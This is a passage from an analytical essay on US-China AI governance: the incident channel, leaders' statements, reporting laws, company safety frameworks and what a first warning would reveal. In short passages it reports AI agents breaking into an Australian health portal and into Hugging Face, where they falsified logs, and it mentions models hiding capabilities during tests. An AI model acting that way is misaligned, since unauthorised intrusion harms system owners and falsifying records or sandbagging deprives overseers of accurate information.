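The researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the best case for having the channel anyway. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, he wrote, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Both governments would want to avoid a war that neither had started, so both have a selfish reason to use the channel, which makes it more likely to last. But because of that selfish reason, a prompt warning in a crisis would be weak evidence that either government believes in reporting for its own sake. A warning about a smaller accident that was embarrassing to the sender and unlikely to come out otherwise would be much stronger evidence.

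On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent mentioned only an exchange of practices, which is a modest step. Explaining how to test whether a model can write malware gives away some expertise, but much of the method is already public. Sharing the results would reveal what the best models can do, and letting the other side run the tests would reveal much more. The two governments could exchange practices for years without either learning whether the other had released a model that failed its tests.

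### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

Before meeting Xi, Trump told the assembled leaders that superintelligence was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said in a speech the day before that the lack of global governance posed an enormous risk. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology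 under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Each leader took the position that suited his country, so their positions are not good evidence that China accepts the norms and the United States does not. The United States leads in frontier AI, and binding rules might slow it down. China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed. It has also been trying to win a larger say in how the world governs AI. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A Chinese government with no interest in safety could have said everything Xi said in Shenzhen.

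The United States is evidently willing to sign international agreements on keeping AI out of the wrong hands, but it has been much less willing to sign ones that limit what American companies may build. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with Britain and eight other partners on protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports.

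On 20 November Trump surprised people at home by telling reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both men wanted moderate regulations for safety. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

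The two statements are compatible, since an opponent of global rules may still like a deal between two leaders. But Trump dismissed regulation in front of foreign leaders and promised guardrails to American journalists, whereas rulers in Krasner's cases tended to profess a norm to foreigners and disregard it at home, as Romania did with equal rights. Krasner's theory can still explain this if the demand for guardrails came from home. KJZZ mentions a run of technology outages, after which Trump replaced his cyber director, and voters in the November midterm elections who had turned against the unchecked building of data centres. Trump may therefore have softened his tone for those voters, or he may have changed his mind after talking to Xi.

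### An understanding with no text

Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement between Trump and Xi. On 20 November he told CNBC they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decisions that SI makes, and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

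VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered far fewer weapons than the new understanding, but both governments put it in writing.

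Bessent's two phrases don't quite match either. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing which lorry to hit, while "major military actions" might not. A general could approve an operation and let software pick every target, and a human would still have taken part. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that, as of the end of November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

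If the promise is this loose, it requires little of the United States, because a Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, already called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Other American plans will be better evidence of what the promise means in practice. On 30 September the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI, and neither had passed. If the administration backed those bills, it would be accepting limits that American courts and Congress could enforce whatever China did.

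The next chance for a written agreement is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Trump has said that Xi plans to come. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) lists the summit's main themes as cutting red tape, energy security and new technologies. Press reports in early December also listed AI regulation, trade and Taiwan as subjects for the two leaders. Unlike another announcement of talks, a signed text that defines an incident and names offices on each side would be a real advance on September.

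### An agent in an Australian government portal

An incident of the kind the channel is for has already happened, though in a third country. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

To judge how anyone behaved, an investigator needs to know when the agent got in, when somebody noticed and when the Australian government heard about it. Any delay in telling the government after somebody noticed is a choice, but the delay before that mostly reflects how well the developer and the portal's operators were watching. That earlier delay is a problem of capacity, like the missing laboratories that kept some African governments from reporting swine flu.

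Even then, the dates are better evidence of a company's conduct than of a state's. In a hypothetical case, an agent breaks in on 1 June, the developer notices on 21 June, and it tells the foreign agency on 6 July. The agency went 35 days without knowing, and the developer's silence accounts for 15 of them. To judge the developer's government, we need to know when it found out. If the developer told it on 23 June, it had 13 days to warn an ally. If it also found out on 6 July, it had nothing to conceal before then, although we might ask why its laws had not required the company to tell it sooner.

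The existing rules would not reliably have got a warning to Australia.

| Rule | Who has to be told | Time limit | Would a break-in that injured nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | The state's emergency office | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in narrow cases, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe |
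| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) |
| Australia's data breach scheme | The privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Yes, if it exposed personal data and serious harm was likely |
| US-China incident channel | The other government | None published | Neither government has published a definition |

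California's law covers "loss of control" of a model only where it causes death or bodily injury. An agent could search through a foreign health ministry's files, and its developer would have nothing to report in its home state unless the agent had also deceived it in a dangerous way. The Australian scheme places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. The reporting period starts only when that organisation has reason to suspect a breach, so it does not start if the developer is the first to know and says nothing.

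None of these rules requires one government to warn another, apart from whatever the United States and China have agreed between themselves, and that would not have covered Australia. Close allies can warn each other informally, but warnings between intelligence partners usually stay secret, so outsiders cannot count them for or against either government.

The incidents seem to have affected diplomacy. Bessent named uncontrollable agents among the threats he wanted to discuss with China, and LaRoche used the OpenAI hacks to argue for the hotline. Yet the Shenzhen meeting ended without a published definition that would establish whether future break-ins must be reported.

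### Acts, costs and checks

The table does not cover why each government acted. Costs are costs to the government itself, and an outside check is one done by somebody who does not answer to that government.

| Act | Cost to the state | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi text | Almost none | None |
| Declining the Paris text (United States, Britain) | Some criticism from other governments | The list of signatories is public |
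| EU enforcement powers over frontier models | Specialist staff, lawsuits and possible American retaliation | Companies can challenge decisions in the EU's courts, but most test reports stay confidential |
| California's and New York's laws | Lobbying by companies and opposition from Washington | The public can read the companies' frameworks, but not most incident reports |
| Revoking the federal duty to share test results | Criticism at home, with no legal penalty | The revocation was public |
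| White House accord | Very little, as it creates no legal duty | Auditors, if they publish |
| British and American testing institutes | Public money and scarce specialists | Some published results, on models that companies choose to share or release openly |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Very little, as it is guidance | None required |
| China's assessments before launch | Regulators' time and slower launches by Chinese companies | Foreigners can test the models with public weights, but cannot see the assessments |
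| US-China incident channel | Little to set up, but an honest alert could expose a weakness | Only the other government would know of an alert |
| Exchange of testing practices | Little for methods, much more for results | None announced |
| Understanding on military decisions | Unclear without a text | None announced |

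## Whether the same mechanisms can work for frontier AI norms

Governments' actions so far reveal little about what their officials believe, but officials might still come to accept the norms of testing, disclosure and reporting in the ways others came to accept norms on pollution or nuclear arms. How likely this is probably differs between the three norms. A government that fears its own country's models has a selfish reason to test them, but much less reason to tell a rival what it finds.

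### Persuasion by scientists

Frontier AI is the kind of technical subject where experts can sway ministers, and its leading scientists know one another. Since 2023 Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or mislead its regulators about what it can do. China's Framework 3.0 later listed similar dangers. This is consistent with the scientists having persuaded Chinese officials, but the officials could also have read about those dangers in American companies' publications.

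Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of an evidence review that governments commissioned after Bletchley. It gives officials shared terms such as "if-then commitments", promises to take a set action if a model reaches a stated level of capability. It does not recommend policies, so a minister can welcome it without accepting any duty.

The best-known work on what Chinese officials think is by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he found that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. He told the Center for Humane Technology that technologists and other experts constantly feed ideas into the Chinese political system, and that he works backwards from regulations to find where the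 ideas came from. Alvarez wanted theories of socialisation to do this kind of tracing through individuals.

The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety has since risen, by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column. The increase shows that more scientists are interested or funded, not that officials agree with them. The columnist thinks the remaining task is to persuade officials that safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

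Persuading Chinese officials may be hard, because some of the Americans who warn most loudly about AI also want China to stay behind. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in an essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. A Chinese official could accept all of Amodei's technical claims and still see his proposal as a way to keep China second. Chinese scientists are more promising persuaders, because officials can hardly dismiss them as agents of American companies. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of them (Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo) on the grounds that such people help to shape policy.

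In Washington, events seem to have had more influence than arguments. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, with putting AI safety back on the agenda for the May 2026 summit. But Trump's position has kept changing. In September he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and two months later he was promising guardrails with Xi. We would expect someone persuaded by an argument to be steadier. Officials alarmed by one model may also relax if a year passes without a disaster.

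Even successful persuasion may cover only part of what the norms require. If scientists convince a minister that a model could help someone make a pathogen, she should want somebody to test the model, but it doesn't follow that she owes a rival government a warning.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, largely accepts this. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. If he is right, governments could keep testing for years without internalising any norm. But as Hurd warned, self-interested governments keep recalculating whether a practice serves them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes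 strong joint action very difficult. A government that tests only for its own protection may cut back if it thinks testing is making it fall behind.

### A cascade with two critical states

Two countries host most frontier AI development, so Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that norms tip once about a third of states adopt them is little help. If, to use invented numbers, 190 of the UN's 193 members required testing before release but the other three trained 95% of frontier models, the norm would cover 98% of states but only 5% of models. The landmine ban could spread without the United States because each new member gave up its own mines, whereas a country with no frontier developer gives up nothing by endorsing a testing norm.

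Johnston's work also suggests that praise and shame would be less effective in a private channel between Washington and Beijing, because they work best when many others are watching.

Other governments still have some influence. The European Union can keep an AI model off its market, and Australia can protest when an American AI agent breaks into its health portal. These actions would be pressure rather than persuasion, but several of the models of norm internalisation described earlier begin with pressure.

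Companies may be a better place to look for a cascade. Twenty of them, including three from China, signed commitments associated with the Seoul summit. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test and control their most capable models, by the Paris summit in February 2025. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Over half of those frameworks dated from that year, so many companies may simply have been meeting the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). So the practice had spread to 60% of the signatories but not to China, where it would matter most.

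### Getting used to an incident line

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A good precedent is the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet naval officers met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, including during the tense early 1980s. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system would not require the United States and China to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

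Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the line would probably also need some full-time technical staff. These staff might then defend the reporting norm inside their own governments. The specialist units that new EU members created seem to have helped in a similar way to keep compliance high after accession.

But officials who use a line only in a crisis will rarely use it, so they won't form a habit. Crisis lines also have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Refusing that call was a protest, so more practice using the line would not have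 helped.

The two governments could use the line for routine business, such as monthly drills, notices of minor incidents and an annual review. But officials can do all of this as ritual too, and a monthly message of "nothing to report" could become as empty as many of the declarations about biological weapons. A better sign of habit would be a duty officer who sends a warning under standing instructions, without first asking politicians whether the timing is convenient.

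### Law and the testing profession

Legal internalisation has begun in California and the EU, where laws now refer to companies' own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its framework. If courts hear such cases, judges will have to decide what the promises mean, and companies' lawyers will apply those decisions in matters no foreign government is following, which is roughly what Koh would expect.

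The same law gives a company a reason to promise as little as possible. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause doesn't break its promise if it continues development. Regulators can partly solve this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's code of practice does.

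Professions can sustain a norm where the law is weak. Doctors and accountants have to qualify, they follow common standards, and a professional body can expel them. People who test frontier models move between companies, government institutes and small non-profits, and they increasingly use similar methods. But they don't need a licence, and no professional body can expel an evaluator who passes a dangerous model to please a client.

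Their position inside companies is often weak as well. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero. Anthropic had one of the stronger commitments to outside review, but it limited the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could find every form in order and have no reason to ask whether the model was safe. Braithwaite and colleagues saw something very similar in nursing homes.

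Stelling and colleagues also estimated how well a company would score if it adopted all the best practices found among the twelve. It would score 75% on governance (the median is 20%) but only 39% on risk analysis (the median is 17%). They suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks and airlines, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Testers could therefore adopt a professional code fairly soon and still lack reliable tests. Some models may also hide what they can do when tested, so a conscientious tester could follow every standard and still reach the wrong answer.

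### When companies do the complying

Because companies do most of the testing and reporting, a government can be sincere while its companies only go through the motions. A company can also take testing more seriously than its government does. Three studies help show how far companies keep their promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration began collecting in July 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave credit only for what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled disagreements by discussion. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

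The scores for sharing information separate form from substance unusually well. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American testing institute, so membership can't show which of them have internalised the norm. Only seven got credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies did best, at 92%, on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half made models that produce neither.

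The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits their other numbers, because eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the other two must have met one each. That makes 8 of a possible 48, or 17%.

Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in the second. This resembles the pattern among states, where early adopters of a norm are more likely to be sincere. But the early signatories also included most of the largest developers, which had more to publish. A low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it did, and there are good reasons not to disclose security measures. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without promising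 anything.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the wording of the 12 frameworks that companies published after Seoul against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On 16 of the criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Meyer and colleagues made a similar argument about weak states with generous constitutions.

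The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it left the grading to seven outside experts, who reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

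| Study | What it graded | Method | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety policies and conduct | Seven reviewers, 37 indicators | F to C+ |

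The companies' grades are a poor guide to their governments' policies. Europe has the most demanding law, yet its leading developer, Mistral, came last. The American federal government had dropped its requirement to share test results, but the three highest grades went to companies based in the United States or owned by an American parent. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full framework, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had promised one at Seoul two years earlier. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation and criticised the companies for leaving safety to the government. Nine companies are too few for statistical conclusions, and Mistral's models may be less dangerous than the leaders', but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if companies simply mirrored their governments.

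The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This condition looks like strategic calculation, but those companies could also believe that pausing is right and that it is useless unless others do it too. If they do believe this, we would expect them to pause when their rivals do.

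The index closed before the autumn, so it does not cover the statements made in September. ABC News reported that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was holding back too, while Trump played down the need for a slowdown. On that occasion the companies supported restraint more than their government did, at least in what they said.

### What counts as an incident

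Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an incident, and the specialists who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what it should cover. Triolo expected one trigger to be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

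These definitions classify one real case differently. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. That would be an incident under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's, since nobody has reported serious physical harm. Under Sisson's it was an accident, although it would have looked deliberate to the people under attack. The Australian break-in would not count under Triolo's definition, because Australia is not one of the two countries.

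Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That leaves a gap for models with public weights. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it against an American bank, the Chinese government may know nothing about the attack.

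Governments could adapt the World Health Organization's two-out-of-four test for outbreaks. The four criteria could be, for instance, that the event was serious, that it surprised the developer, that it could cross a border and that another government might mistake it for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in meets at least two of these.

Even a good definition would depend on companies telling their government what had happened. Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic rules that require large developers to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may have no information to pass on.

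### Telling a rival what a model can do

Unlike a report of a disease outbreak, a report of an AI incident may reveal a country's strength as well as its misfortune. An account of how an AI agent broke into a power company's systems shows that the country has an agent able to do so, and perhaps how to build another. Sheehan similarly argues that in some areas, working out how to test for a dangerous ability is close to working out how to create it.

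He thinks the two governments can manage this by choosing what to share. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Where technical details are too risky to share, officials can discuss general approaches to testing. After an incident, they can share when it happened, which systems were affected and whether the agent has stopped, without revealing how it got in.

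Secrecy still makes silence hard to interpret. An official who believes in disclosure may hold back a result because it would help an enemy, and one who doesn't believe in disclosure can give the same reason. The worry about helping an enemy has some basis. Lim and Kok report that in September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. Apart from that dispute, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

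### Slow norms and fast models

Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty countries, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year. If officials need a decade to internalise a testing rule, it may by then address dangers that no longer matter. They would then be following the rule for its own sake, which is what Merton originally meant by ritualism.

Rapid change also gives companies an excuse for weakening their commitments. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. Some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific, and without published reasons outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat.

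But some norms take hold quickly, as the prompt reports of bird flu soon after SARS showed. The lasting part of a norm can also be quite general. The principle "warn people your accident may hurt" will apply to next year's models as well as this year's, even if every test changes. Establishing it may take a shock like SARS, though, and the Hugging Face break-in was much milder.

### Observations that would discriminate

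An observer who wants to know whether a government holds these norms should look for acts that would be unattractive if it didn't.

| Observation | Why a performer would avoid it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The government reports an embarrassing incident unprompted | It reveals a weakness nobody else would have found | Officials knew the story was about to leak |
| A government test delays a leading domestic model | It costs the developer money and may cost the country its lead | The model was late anyway |
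| The government keeps testing after a rival stops | It can no longer expect anything in return | The tests also serve another purpose, such as censorship |
| A government institute publishes a bad result about a domestic company | It helps foreign competitors | The company had quarrelled with the government |
| Officials answer detailed questions about their tests | They can't do so without having done the work | Their superiors may ignore them |

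Sheehan relies on the last of these. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' claims to take a danger very seriously, but he thinks a long conversation often shows whether the officials have put real thought into it. This is better evidence than fluent use of a norm's language, because knowing why a test failed is harder to fake than knowing what to call it. He cautions that it does not guarantee action.

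An offer to test more in return for American chips would suggest that China hadn't internalised the norm. Sheehan thinks that half-hearted concessions won't make AI safer, and that the United States should walk away if a bargain is all China wants. Such an offer wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a government that meant to test anyway might still try to get something in return.

When a developer says it has delayed a model for safety reasons, the announcement alone is weak evidence that it has internalised a norm, because the developer could be citing safety to hide a failure. The evidence is stronger if the developer said beforehand which test result would stop the release, an outside tester then found that result, and the developer fixed the problem before releasing the model. If the developer delayed the release voluntarily, the delay is some evidence of the company's commitment to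 the norm but almost none of the government's.

### The first notification between Washington and Beijing

Suppose one of the two governments sends the other its first warning about an AI incident. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the warning, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender holds the reporting norm. The table gives the chance that a government would send a warning in three situations.

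| Incident | Sent if the norm is held | Sent if it is only performed | Ratio | Chance the norm is held, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers have already reported it | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 32% |
| It is secret, but the other side may soon mistake it for an attack | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| It is secret, embarrassing and unlikely to come out | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |

A warning that prevents a war could be the most valuable message ever sent over the line, but it raises the estimate by only nine points.

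A warning about a secret, embarrassing incident is far more informative, but the recipient may not be able to tell it from a warning by a government that has just learned of a coming leak. If the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the government knew of a coming leak, the chances of a warning become 65% for a government that holds the norm and 32.5% for one that doesn't. The ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the estimated probability that the government holds the norm rises only to 46%. Finding out who else knew about the incident, and when, would therefore help the recipient judge whether a leak prompted the warning.

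A government's silence about an embarrassing incident would be weak evidence. If the other side later learned of an incident that the government had never mentioned, the estimate would fall from 30% to 21%. If developers tell their government about only half of such incidents, the estimate would fall only to 26%, because the government may not have known.

Both governments have presented the channel as an achievement, so each also has a reason to send the first warning about some harmless incident, to show that the line works. That reason doesn't apply to later warnings, so one sent when relations are bad and nobody is writing about the channel would be better evidence that the norm has been internalised.
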